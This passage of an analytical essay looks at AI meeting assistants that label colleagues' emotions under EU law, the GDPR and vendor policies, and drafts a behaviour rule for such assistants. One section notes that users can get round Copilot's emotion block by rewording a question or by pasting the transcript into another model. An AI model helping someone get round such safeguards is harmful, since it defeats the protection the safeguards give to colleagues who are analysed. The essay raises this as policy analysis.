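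A tag such as [sighs] is permitted as a description of what Priya did, but it becomes a problem if the language model infers from it that she was resentful. The tag came from technical processing of her voice, although the vendor could argue that the model received only text. If converting her voice to text were enough to avoid the ban, anyone could do so by having one program write "flat voice, low pitch" and another infer the emotion. A tag such as [angrily] is worse because the software that wrote it has already identified an emotion. If Marcus typed "(sighs)" into his own notes, the tag would probably not count as biometric data, because no software would have processed Priya's voice.

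An emotion label is harder to defend if the model that produced it processed the meeting's audio. The vendor could say that the label came from Priya's words, and Peng and Nuchged found that audio models' answers mostly followed the words. But the vendor would have to show this for the particular label, which would be difficult. It would be simpler to use the audio only for transcription and give a separate model the plain text.

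Students in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment inferred thoughts and feelings better when they could hear the speakers, so the law may permit less accurate guesses from text while banning more accurate ones from voices. Stricter rules for voices and faces are still justified, although they don't make labels based on text more accurate. Priya chose her words for Dana and Marcus to hear, but she has less control over her voice and face, and an employer that analyses them can learn things she was trying not to show.

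The guidelines prohibit "monitoring the emotional tone in hybrid work teams" by inferring emotions from the voices and images in video calls, even though they acknowledge that such systems typically aim to improve social awareness and prevent conflict. An assistant that sees video is still allowed to report that Priya frowned. It can also report that her camera went off, which it can learn from the meeting platform without analysing her face.

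The law is harder to apply to a summary that describes the whole group, such as "The room was tense." The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that the definition of emotion recognition leaves out groups, and the guidelines say that measuring the general noise and mood in a crowd does not infer any particular person's emotions. But software that reads each face in a three-person meeting and averages the results has first inferred the emotions of three individuals. The guidelines' example of hybrid teams suggests that reporting only the average would not make this lawful. Measuring how loudly 400 people applauded would be much closer to measuring the noise of a crowd.

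### When emotion is only an extra feature

Most meeting assistants are designed to record what people decided, and any emotion inference is a side feature. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions.

The argument that a meeting assistant isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act depends on the assistant's purpose. The Act defines such a system as one "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions, and Recital 44 refers to systems intended for this use. The guidelines also exclude some systems whose main aim is not to assess employees' emotions, such as software that looks for aggressive behaviour at a football stadium and unavoidably films the security staff too.

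A vendor could also argue from the 2026 amendments that an assistant is not prohibited merely because it can infer emotions. For the new prohibitions on sexual material, lawmakers specified that a vendor can break the law without intending the output, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and the vendor has no adequate safeguards. They wrote no such rule for inferring emotions.

However, a product can have more than one purpose. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose depends on what its provider says in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a vendor that advertises mood reports makes them one of the product's purposes. Article 5(1)(f) also bans using AI to infer emotions at work, whatever else the software is for.

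In one of the guidelines' examples, a college may use eye-tracking software to catch students cheating in an online exam, but the ban applies if the college also uses it to detect anxiety. Another example involves stadium software that is aimed at the crowd and films staff by accident. That example gives a meeting vendor little help, because an assistant that labels an employee's emotions is aimed at someone the ban protects. A court would probably apply the ban to an advertised emotion feature that uses voices or faces, even if it is a small part of the product.

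The answer is less certain for a general-purpose model that processes meeting audio but has no emotion feature. Suppose Dana asks it how Priya felt, and it infers an answer from Priya's tone of voice. According to BioDiritto's account of the guidelines, providers of general-purpose systems should use safeguards, usage restrictions and instructions to reduce foreseeable prohibited uses. Employers must not bypass those safeguards. Dana's question is easy to foresee, since a Microsoft help page once suggested asking about the mood of a meeting. If the assistant adds an emotion label nobody asked for, the vendor can more plausibly say it never intended this. That defence would weaken once customers reported the problem.

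### Medical and safety reasons

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. The exception also does not cover general monitoring of staff for stress, burnout or depression, even if the employer has good intentions. Measuring stress may be lawful where a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, for example around hazardous chemicals, but the employer may not use the results to judge anyone's work. The European Commission also expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

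The guidelines do say that emotion recognition may assist employees with autism and improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf, and a footnote mentions helping employees understand colleagues' emotions. This seems to permit the help described in the case for reporting emotion. But the guidelines also say that "therapeutic uses" means uses of medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. They do not explain whether a tool that tells a blind employee "Priya sounds annoyed" needs a CE mark, which an ordinary meeting assistant would not have.

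Even a tool that qualifies must meet conditions. According to the guidelines, the employer must consult workers or their representatives, and data protection law will also require consent, presumably from the colleagues whose voices and faces the tool analyses. The employer may not reuse the data, so the label could not appear in the summary sent to everyone. The Act also requires employers to inform people exposed to emotion recognition. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Priya would therefore be told that a colleague's software was interpreting her voice. EU countries can also remove the medical exception at work.

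Many disabled users can get help without relying on the exception, because an assistant can describe a frown or explain what a phrase may mean without inferring anyone's emotions from biometric data.

The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. By the same reasoning, software that privately shows workers how their own faces might look to others could be lawful. A court might be stricter, because Article 5(1)(f) contains only the medical and safety exceptions.

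### When a summary becomes an appraisal

An assistant that labels emotions from text alone may still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules permit such systems but require safeguards such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

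An assistant that lists decisions and tasks does not obviously do any of this. But if Dana uses it to write Priya's spring appraisal, it is helping to evaluate a worker. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that users of multi-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot determine the specific use. If that use is high-risk, the user may take on the duties that the Act normally gives to the provider. Dana's employer could therefore take on those duties even though it bought the software to take minutes.

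The Commission published draft guidance on these rules on 19 May 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis, a system that systematically evaluates workers is likely to be high-risk even if it doesn't directly affect their hours or pay. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's reliability or behaviour. A comment that someone "struggles to accept decisions" would be a fair example of the result.

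The draft is more lenient toward tools that help the worker. Training software that gives feedback only to the employee is not high-risk, and neither is a writing assistant that tidies promotion reports after people have made the final decisions. Priya could therefore ask how she came across in the meeting without creating the same legal problem as Dana.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not delay the ban on emotion inference, which had already been in force for more than a year.

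### Priya's rights over the label

The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person whether it comes from a face, a voice or a transcript. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data, because personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. The statement "Priya was resentful" in a meeting summary would therefore be Priya's personal data, even if it is false.

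Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose an organization uses it for. People read meeting minutes to learn what happened, so they will take the label as a statement about Priya. The employer would therefore have a poor defence if it said the label accurately records the assistant's opinion, although the same defence would be reasonable for a research log of how the software performed. The GDPR also makes the employer responsible for demonstrating that it complies, and without a self-report from Priya, it has almost no evidence to offer.

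Under Article 15, Priya can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The copy could include Dana's chat with the assistant if the employer keeps it, although the employer would have to consider Dana's rights too. Under Article 16, Priya can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding her own statement. If she disputes a label, she can ask the employer under Article 18 to restrict using the label while it checks whether the label is accurate.

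Article 21 may be more useful, because it doesn't require Priya to prove what she felt. If the employer justifies the summaries by its "legitimate interests", a common legal basis for this kind of processing, she can object for reasons relating to her own situation. The employer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. It might have such reasons for keeping a record of who agreed to the launch date, but it is hard to think of any that would justify keeping a guess about her mood.

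Even if Priya suspects that a label exists, she may be reluctant to send her employer a formal legal request over one sentence, particularly if Dana will hear about it.

Regulators can intervene without waiting for a worker to act. In 2022, for example, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles by using AI to recognize customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. The authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator wanted employees' interests weighed separately because of their subordinate position.

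The regulator treated the results as ordinary personal data, without explicitly classifying them as biometric, and based its decision on the GDPR's general rules. The same reasoning could therefore apply to emotion labels from a transcript. However, this is one national authority's decision about voice analysis, and a regulator might be less concerned about an occasional sentence in a summary than about software that routinely analyses calls.

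### Platform workers and the proposals for everyone else

The Platform Work Directive covers only people who work through digital labour platforms, such as app-based couriers and drivers. Article 7 bars a platform's automated monitoring and decision-making systems from processing any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. A platform that scores the text of couriers' messages for frustration would break this rule. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

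The directive would not help Priya, who has an ordinary job. Lawmakers would also need to word it carefully if they extended it to meetings. "Marcus said he was worried about testing time" is arguably personal data about Marcus's emotional state, although he chose to share it and the project may depend on someone remembering it. A rule against inferring emotions would allow that sentence, but a rule against processing any data about emotions might forbid it.

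In December 2025, the European Parliament called for a similar ban for workers in general, as part of a proposed law on how employers use algorithms to manage people. Parliament cannot formally introduce such a law, so it asked the Commission to do so. Any new rules would most likely be part of the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission had planned to propose by the end of 2026. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on a text, so a general ban is unlikely to affect meeting assistants for some years.

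The AI Act's list of prohibited practices could also change. The Commission must consider once a year whether to amend it, according to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU. EU countries need not wait for either process, because the Act lets them adopt rules on workplace AI that are more favourable to workers.

### Britain and Illinois

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(f), so a British employer has to justify emotion inference under general data protection and employment law. Faegre Drinker notes that the UK data protection regulator's guidance on monitoring workers stresses transparency, necessity and accountability, and that UK law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. These rules give employers more room to argue their case than the EU ban does. An employer could try to show that analysing voices was necessary, but it would have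 to explain why asking people was not enough.

The United States has no federal ban either. The best-known state law on biometric data, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies that collect voiceprints or scans of facial geometry to tell people what they are collecting and why, and to get a written release. The law matters for meeting assistants that use voiceprints to tell speakers apart, but it does not prohibit an assistant from calling someone resentful. Its treatment of consent at work also differs sharply from Europe's, because an employer can make signing the release a condition of employment.

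## Limits already set by vendors and AI developers

A British or American employer may not break any law by asking an assistant how a colleague felt in a meeting, but the software may not answer. Since March 2026, Microsoft has reportedly blocked such questions for everyone who uses Copilot in Teams meetings. The block applies even though Copilot works from people's words, and the EU's ban on emotion inference probably doesn't cover inferences from words. Other vendors sell software that scores the mood of a meeting.

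### How Microsoft's rule changed

Microsoft first restricted the reading of faces, announcing in June 2022 that it would stop selling facial recognition technology that predicts a person's emotions, gender or age (Mui, *A.I. that guesses your emotions could be misused*, 2022). Copilot in Teams later inferred emotions from what people said. A participant could ask whether somebody in the meeting was happy and get an answer, as Office 365 for IT Pros shows in *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings*.

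In late 2024 Microsoft gave employers a way to stop Copilot from discussing anyone's emotions, personal traits or performance. The restriction was off by default and applied only to users an administrator had added to a group. Those users could not turn it off, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice published by Cloudscout (2024), a service that tracks changes to Microsoft products.

The setting stopped Copilot from answering a user's questions about colleagues' emotions, but colleagues could still ask about that user's. If Priya's employer had put her in the group because she disliked having her mood analysed, Dana, who was not in the group, could still have asked Copilot how Priya felt and got an answer. To protect Priya, the administrator would have had to restrict everyone who might ask about her.

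The setting was also easy to get wrong. Administrators had to send a command to a Microsoft programming interface, and the change could take a day to work. Cloudscout's record of edits to the notice shows that Microsoft at first described "true" as leaving Copilot unrestricted, when it blocked the answers. Microsoft had corrected the notice by mid-December. Until then, an administrator who followed it could have left the answers on while believing that Copilot would refuse.

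Microsoft made the larger change in March 2026, when it replaced the separate version of Copilot in Teams meetings with its general Microsoft 365 Copilot. It told customers about the consequences in notice MC1246010, dated 6 March. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats*, Microsoft extended its block on answers about sentiment from chosen groups to all users and planned to retire the setting's interface on 19 March. Employers therefore seem to have no way to turn these answers back on. The article links the decision to Microsoft's Responsible AI principles, under which the company blocks judgments about human emotion and output about workers' performance.

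That account of the notice is second-hand, and Microsoft's own reference page for the setting describes the earlier arrangement, with the block off by default. Users get little explanation of refusals. Microsoft's FAQ for Copilot in Teams, last updated in June 2025, says that Copilot will not respond to a query that violates Responsible AI guidelines, but does not mention emotion. Someone who asks about a colleague's mood and is refused may not know which part of the question caused the refusal.

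### What Copilot refuses and what it still answers

Microsoft's reference page says the restriction covers "certain questions related to inferring emotions, behavior, or judgments". The word "certain" leaves the boundary vague, but Office 365 for IT Pros gives examples of questions that Copilot declined under the 2024 setting, including whether a participant was happy and who had made the most positive contribution. According to the article, the setting also stopped people from asking whether a named colleague was participating.

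Only the question about happiness is about an emotion. The question about the best contribution calls for an evaluation, and a transcript can provide much of the evidence of whether somebody is participating. Microsoft's rule is therefore much broader than a ban on inferring emotions, and it can block reports of observable behaviour.

Some of this breadth is justified. A manager who can't ask whether Marcus was anxious could ask who seemed least committed to the launch, and the answer might hurt Marcus more. But a rule that covers participation also blocks harmless questions. If Dana is chairing the meeting and wants to know whether Marcus has had a chance to speak, a count of his remarks would help her include him.

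Copilot can still help users learn what positions people took. Microsoft's help page suggests asking where people disagree, how a particular participant responded to a proposal, and what holes that participant's argument has. The last question invites criticism of a named colleague, but Dana can check the criticism against what the colleague said. She could still learn what Priya said about the new date, and would lose only the guess about resentment.

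One reader of Office 365 for IT Pros objected that people will keep making biased judgments about each other, but now without a second opinion from AI. Dana loses little from the block, but an autistic user could lose more, and published descriptions of the block mention no exception for accessibility. Such a user could still ask what "Fine. We'll do it your way" usually signals in English, but it is unclear whether Copilot would treat this as a question about emotion.

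The answer may depend on how Microsoft enforces the rule. Its application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a public description of how the product works and how the company tests it, lists two general ways to prevent unwanted output. Microsoft adds its own instructions to the language model's input, and it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on users' questions and the model's answers. The card does not specify which method stops questions about emotion.

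Both methods can make mistakes. A classifier that catches "Was Priya happy?" might miss "Do I owe Priya an apology?", which requires much the same guess. It might also block "Was the customer happy with the demo?" even if the customer had said so in the meeting. Microsoft acknowledges that it is hard to block all inappropriate content. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often Copilot refuses questions about emotion, or how often it answers when the user rewords them.

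The rule also covers only Copilot, and the models it uses are available elsewhere. The application card names OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series and two of Anthropic's Claude models as examples. Dana could copy the transcript into another product built on one of these models and ask about Priya there. A meeting organizer can make this harder by turning off copying and forwarding of transcripts in Teams, but Dana could still type seven words from memory.

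### Recaps that nobody asked for

All the descriptions of Microsoft's block concern answers to users' questions. None of them extends the block to the meeting recaps that Teams also produces, so they don't rule out a recap that calls Priya frustrated.

Microsoft advises employers to tell staff that starting transcription automatically turns on a meeting's AI features and recap, and that meetings that must avoid AI should not use transcription. In November 2026, Topedia Blog's *Intelligent Recap in Teams can now stay off when Copilot is turned on* reported that Microsoft had separated the recap from Copilot, so people with a Copilot Premium licence can now use Copilot in a meeting without starting the recap. The change does not let them control whether a recap describes anyone's feelings.

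Users can also shape the recap by supplying a template or instructions for the software to follow. Microsoft planned to finish rolling out these custom summaries by late February 2026, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Teams*, a repost of the company's notice. Dana could ask for a line on how each person took the decision, which amounts to requesting emotion labels. A filter that checked only chat questions would miss her instruction. Checking the finished text could catch "Priya was resentful" however it was requested.

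Microsoft may already have a test that, if run on meeting recaps, could find unsupported emotion labels without flagging feelings that people had stated. The application card lists "ungrounded attributes" among the risks for which the company tested Copilot, but doesn't define the term. Microsoft's documentation for software developers describes an evaluation with the same name, which looks for answers that the source material does not support and that also make a claim about someone's emotional state or a protected characteristic such as race. This evaluation should flag "Priya was resentful", which the transcript does not support, but not "Marcus said he was worried", which it does.

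### Products that score the mood of a meeting

Other companies have marketed tools that assess the mood of a meeting. In 2022 Zoom introduced Zoom IQ for Sales, which analysed recorded sales calls for engagement and sentiment. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, and more than two dozen other organizations publicly asked Zoom to abandon emotion analysis. The notetaking company Fireflies has offered sentiment analysis of what people say. Its competitor Read AI has scored meetings for engagement and sentiment, using video and sound as well as words.

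Sentiment scores based only on text probably fall outside the AI Act's ban, while scores based on employees' voices or faces probably break it. "Engagement" scores are harder to classify. Counting how often people spoke doesn't involve inferring emotion, but lowering someone's score because they look bored does.

A score can also be harder to dispute than a label. If a summary describes Priya as resentful, she can deny it. If it gives her a sentiment score of 38 out of 100, neither she nor Dana can tell what that means about her. The number might reflect the word "fine", a frown, or a long discussion of software bugs, an unpleasant subject that people may still enjoy discussing.

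### Rules for companies that build on the models

AI developers also restrict what their customers may do. These restrictions are contract terms, so a company that breaks them may lose access to the service. The terms don't by themselves make a model refuse a request.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct forbids customers who build software with the company's AI services from inferring people's emotional states from "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", such as facial expressions, facial movements and speech patterns. The rule applies in every country, in and outside work, with no medical exception. The code permits some uses of AI that would otherwise break its rules, but only for building and testing safety systems.

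The code does not mention text. "Speech patterns" more likely refers to how a voice sounds than to habits that a transcript preserves, such as Priya's short answers, because the phrase appears beside facial movements in a list of bodily and behavioural characteristics. On that reading, a company could use Microsoft's services to build a meeting assistant that infers emotions from transcripts, although Microsoft's own assistant refuses to do this.

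The same code distinguishes facial expressions from feelings. It bars inferring sensitive attributes such as race or religion, but it does not count the position of a person's mouth, "e.g., smile or frown", as a sensitive attribute. Software may therefore report that Priya frowned, which the AI Act also allows.

OpenAI's wording covers more of what a meeting assistant does. Its customer help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, lists inferring emotions in workplaces or educational settings as a prohibited practice, unless a medical or safety exception applies. The prohibition is not limited to biometric data. OpenAI's general usage policies that took effect in October 2025 include a similar prohibition and also apply to customers outside the EU.

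Read literally, those policies forbid an assistant built on OpenAI's models from calling Priya resentful based only on her words. They would even forbid Dana from asking ChatGPT for the same guess. OpenAI may have meant to forbid only what the AI Act prohibits, since it borrowed the Act's categories and exceptions. But a vendor that relies on this narrower reading risks breaching its contract as well as breaking the law.

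Anthropic and Google use more general language. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers from tracking a person's emotional state without consent. This could apply to text, since the rule covers tracking regardless of the kind of data. An assistant that compiled a colleague's moods over a year of meetings would clearly be tracking them, while answering one question about one remark probably would not count. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, updated in December 2024, bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent but does not mention emotions.

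These policies require Priya's own consent, and staying in a meeting she knows the software is recording is not enough.

### Instructions for the models themselves

Developers can also train a model to decline certain inferences for all customers. OpenAI did this in 2024 for GPT-4o, which could take in speech directly. In the system card, a public report on the model's risks and tests, OpenAI defined "ungrounded inference" as a conclusion about a speaker that the audio alone could not establish, such as race, intelligence or political views. It trained the model to refuse requests for such conclusions and to answer cautiously about traits that audio can plausibly reveal, such as an accent. The share of test requests that the model handled correctly rose from 60% to 84%.

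The examples in those definitions did not include emotion. This makes some sense for a voice assistant, because users may want it to notice when they sound upset. But the principle could cover some feelings, since El-Tawil and colleagues' audio model could not predict how excited speakers said they were. OpenAI's later usage policies explicitly mentioned emotion but put the duty on customers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has dealt with people outside the conversation mainly as a matter of privacy. The February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since reorganized, prohibited the model from providing private or sensitive information about people and noted that what counts as private depends partly on context. That rule fits a request for someone's home address better than it fits Dana's question, because Dana already has the transcript and wants an interpretation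 of it.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is also general. It asks Claude to consider the interests of both the people whose instructions it follows and the other people its actions affect. It also asks Claude to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, among other values, and not to express more confidence than it has. In Dana's meeting, Priya is one of the other people affected. A model could follow all of this and decline to guess how she felt, or tell Dana that Priya may have been annoyed but that the transcript isn't enough to be sure.

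General principles let a model treat Dana's wish to apologize differently from a request for material to use in Priya's appraisal. But two users with the same transcript can then get different answers, and an employer can't tell staff in advance what the assistant will write about them. Copilot's block is more predictable, though it can also stop a harmless question about who has spoken. A more specific rule could distinguish these cases by the kind of statement the assistant makes.

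| Rule | What it covers | Default | Who can change it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Teams, from late 2024 | Answers about emotions, traits and performance, including answers based on words | Off | The employer's administrators | People outside the chosen group could still ask |
| Copilot in Teams, since March 2026 | The same kinds of answer; recaps not mentioned | On for all users | Apparently only Microsoft | None reported |
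| Microsoft's code of conduct, 2025 | Emotions inferred from faces, speech patterns and similar characteristics; text not mentioned | Binds all customers | Microsoft | Building and testing safety systems |
| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | Emotions inferred at work or in education, with no limit on the kind of data | Bind all customers | OpenAI | Medical and safety reasons |
| Anthropic's usage policy, September 2025 | Tracking a person's emotional state | Binds all customers | Anthropic | The person's consent |
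| Google's prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people; emotions not named | Binds all users | Google | The person's consent |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | The interests and privacy of people outside the conversation; no specific rule on colleagues' emotions | Guides the model | Anthropic | Left to the model's judgment |

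## Writing a rule an assistant can follow

A specification, a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave, can leave the treatment of colleagues to the model's judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. Care could lead a model to leave Priya's mood out of a summary, or to mention it so that somebody checks on her.

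An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains why a developer might write specific defaults anyway. Working out every answer from general principles during a conversation is impractical and makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. Predictability matters here because Priya has to choose her words before she sees what the assistant writes about them.

### Five rules for the same meeting

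Five possible rules would produce quite different summaries of the launch meeting.

| Rule | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Refuse all talk of emotion | "The launch moves to the 14th." |
| Infer freely, with hedges | "The launch moves to the 14th. Priya seemed resentful, and Marcus appeared anxious." |
| Infer only on request | "The launch moves to the 14th. Marcus said he was worried about testing time." If Dana asks about Priya: "She probably resented the decision." |
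| Let the employer decide | Any of the above, depending on a setting |
| Report only what people said or did, and attribute every stated feeling to its speaker | "The launch moves to the 14th. Priya agreed, saying that the team was again doing it Dana's way. Marcus said he was worried about testing time." |

A ban on all mention of emotion is the easiest rule to enforce, since a filter could catch most violations. But the filter would also remove the one warning about the launch, because "worried" is an emotion word. Letting the assistant infer emotions freely gives absent colleagues the most information, but it also gives Priya the most false labels, and the hedges may disappear when someone summarizes the summary.

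An assistant that infers emotions only on request produces far fewer labels, and they should be right somewhat more often. But Priya doesn't know that Dana asked, and Dana can paste the answer into an appraisal.

Letting the employer decide suits organizations with unusual needs, such as a laboratory that studies meetings. It also gives the choice to the employer who writes Priya's appraisals. Microsoft's 2024 setting worked this way, and it left the inferences on unless an administrator turned them off.

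A rule to report only words and actions omits feelings nobody expressed. It also makes summaries longer, and the assistant still has to choose between verbs such as "said" and "complained". These drawbacks are smaller than those of the other four rules, so this rule is the one worth drafting.

### A first draft

> When you describe a meeting participant other than the user, report what that person said or did. Do not state or imply that they felt an emotion unless they said so. If they did, keep their wording and name them as the source: "Marcus said he was worried about testing time." Do not replace an emotion with a judgement of character or motive, such as "defensive" or "disengaged". Always include objections and unresolved concerns, even when the speaker used emotional words. If the user asks how someone felt and that person did not say, briefly tell the user that, then give the person's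 relevant words or actions. This applies to summaries, answers and anything you later write from them.

An editor can apply the second sentence by checking in the transcript whether the person said it. Keeping the speaker's wording stops "worried" from becoming "anxious". The rule includes the sentence about character and motive because a model barred from writing "resentful" could write "difficult" instead, which would do Priya more harm. *DIAL-SUMMER* likewise counts an added explanation of why a speaker said something as an error in a summary.

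Without the sentence about objections, an assistant could follow the rule by leaving out Marcus's concern. The instruction on answering questions is meant to prevent bare refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older model, and found that 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Dana wouldn't learn from that reply what she could usefully ask.

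### Where the draft fails

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples in the latest Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The launch meeting is also a fairly easy example.

Sarcasm is harder for the draft rule to handle. Suppose Marcus says, "Two whole days for testing. What could go wrong?" An assistant that follows the draft could write "Marcus said that two days of testing carried no risk", which keeps to his literal words but reverses his meaning. The rule should require the assistant to quote any remark that may be sarcastic or a joke.

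If Priya cries on camera, "Priya cried" reports observable behaviour, so the draft rule would allow it in a summary sent to the whole department. A considerate person taking minutes would leave it out, even though it is accurate. They would also leave out some true self-reports, such as Marcus mentioning that he is exhausted because his father is in hospital. People who missed the meeting need to know only that it stopped for ten minutes and that the budget item moved to Thursday. The rule therefore needs to test for relevance as well as evidence.

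A manager who asks "Who is unhappy with the plan?" often wants to know who objects to it. The assistant can answer by listing the concerns people raised, without calling anybody unhappy. But if Dana then asks who has been most negative this year, the assistant could reply with only accurate quotations and still give her a file on Marcus. If she instead asks what people said about testing time this year, the assistant would collect remarks by topic, and Marcus would appear only where he contributed. The rule should forbid collecting one person's remarks to judge their attitude.

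The draft does worst with an autistic user who asks what Priya's reply may have meant. The assistant would answer that Priya didn't say how she felt and then repeat her seven words, which the user already has. The user needs the assistant to explain the wording and its main possible readings, or only its most common use if several readings would be hard to handle. The assistant should offer this to everybody, so nobody has to disclose a diagnosis to get it. Dana will get it too, which is acceptable if the readings stay out of records and the assistant doesn't pick one as what Priya actually felt.

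A possible threat of self-harm conflicts with the relevance test. Suppose Marcus says near the end of a call, "I don't think I want to be here any more", and nobody responds. He may mean the meeting, the job or his life. The first draft would show the remark to everyone who gets the summary, and a rule against including personal matters would leave it out. The assistant should promptly pass his exact words to someone who can check on him.

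The earlier formula for deciding when to speak, p > F / (F + M), gives a very low threshold for possible danger. If missing a real danger (M) is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (F), the assistant should speak when the chance of danger is above 1%. It should still ignore remarks like "this deadline is killing me", or the people it alerts will stop reading the alerts. The employer would have to name a contact for these alerts before switching the assistant on, because an automatic summary has no user waiting for an answer and the meeting's organizer may be part of the problem.

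As worded, the draft rule mishandles harassment complaints. Suppose Priya says to Dana in a meeting, "Marcus is humiliated every time you mock his estimates, and you do it on purpose." The draft forbids reporting that Marcus felt humiliated, because Marcus didn't say so, and it doesn't cover Priya's claim about Dana's motive. A summary that said only "Priya raised a point about communication" would hide a complaint. The assistant should report the whole claim and attribute it to Priya. If Marcus later asks for every occasion since March when Dana interrupted him, the assistant can list them, because they are things Dana did to him and he can check each one against the recording.

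A summary can misstate a group's view without using any emotion words. "The team supported the 14th" counts Marcus as a supporter, although he only raised a concern. Khairy and colleagues found that unjustified quantities made up 16.9% of the meeting assistants' failures, and "everyone agreed" would be an obvious example. An assistant should not count a participant's silence as agreement.

The draft doesn't restrict what the assistant tells Priya about her own tone, since she is then the user. If she asks whether she sounded annoyed, it can tell her that "Again" may come across as a complaint. The assistant should identify her by the account she has signed in with, because anybody can type "I'm Priya". If Dana asks whether she was too harsh with Priya, the assistant can comment on Dana's words but not on how Priya took them.

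### The revised rule

> When you describe a meeting participant other than the user:
>
> 1. Report what the person said or did. Do not state or imply a feeling, motive or trait unless someone in the meeting stated it. If someone did, name the speaker and keep the wording.
> 2. Do not hint at a feeling, motive or trait with words such as "defensive" or "disengaged".
> 3. Quote any remark that may be sarcastic or a joke.
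> 4. Include objections, complaints and unresolved concerns. Do not treat silence as agreement.
> 5. Leave tears, health and other personal matters out of shared summaries, unless the person asks you to include them or readers need them to understand a decision.
> 6. Do not rank people by mood or attitude, or collect one person's remarks across meetings to judge their mood or attitude.
> 7. If the user privately asks what a remark meant, use only the words to explain how people use such phrases, and give the main possible readings. Do not present any reading as the person's actual feeling or put any of them in a record.
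> 8. If someone's words suggest a danger to life, promptly give the exact words to the user or the employer's named contact, and urge them to check on the person. Keep the words out of the shared summary.

If Dana asks how Priya took the new date, the assistant could now reply: "Priya agreed, saying 'Fine. We'll do it your way. Again.' She didn't say how she felt. People often use this wording to agree reluctantly, and sometimes as a joke. 'Again' suggests she had an earlier decision in mind, so you could ask her about it." The assistant can also point out that an apology would take little effort, which is true whatever Priya felt.

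The revised rule is about twice as long as the draft, and items 5 and 8 require judgments that a model will sometimes get wrong. For example, an assistant might drop Marcus's remark about exhaustion even though it was his reason for refusing a deadline. A developer who wanted a shorter rule could keep only items 1, 2 and 4 and accept more mistakes in unusual cases.

### Who may change it

The 2025 Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Context alone can override a "guideline", so if OpenAI made this rule a guideline, Dana's question about Priya's feelings might be enough to override it. A user can override a "user" instruction by asking explicitly. Developers who build products on the model can change "developer" defaults, while only OpenAI can change "system" and "root" rules. Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version.

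A rule that protects Priya has to be one the user can't override. Dana can consent to risks to herself, such as acting on a wrong answer, but not to the risk that Priya gets a worse appraisal, because Dana doesn't bear that risk and may gain from the information. So she can't authorize the assistant to write "Priya was resentful" by accepting responsibility for it, though she can add her own impression in a signed comment.

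Employers should be able to tighten the rule but not loosen it. For example, an employer might switch off item 7 after a dispute in which managers misused the readings. If employers could switch off item 1, workers would lose its protection in the workplaces where managers most wanted emotion labels.

OpenAI generally gives developers wide latitude because it reasons that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. That reasoning works for Dana, whose employer could buy another product if she and other users complained, but not for colleagues like Priya, because labelling their emotions may make a product more attractive to the employer who pays for it. Developers should therefore decide only which products the rule covers. A tool for analysing film dialogue doesn't need it, and neither does a study whose participants have freely agreed to have their emotions inferred. In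 the Model Spec's terms, it would be a system-level rule for workplace meetings.

Priya should be able to loosen the rule for herself by stating what she felt, either in the meeting or in a comment on the summary. A checkbox that let the assistant infer her feelings in future would be riskier, because her manager might expect her to tick it.

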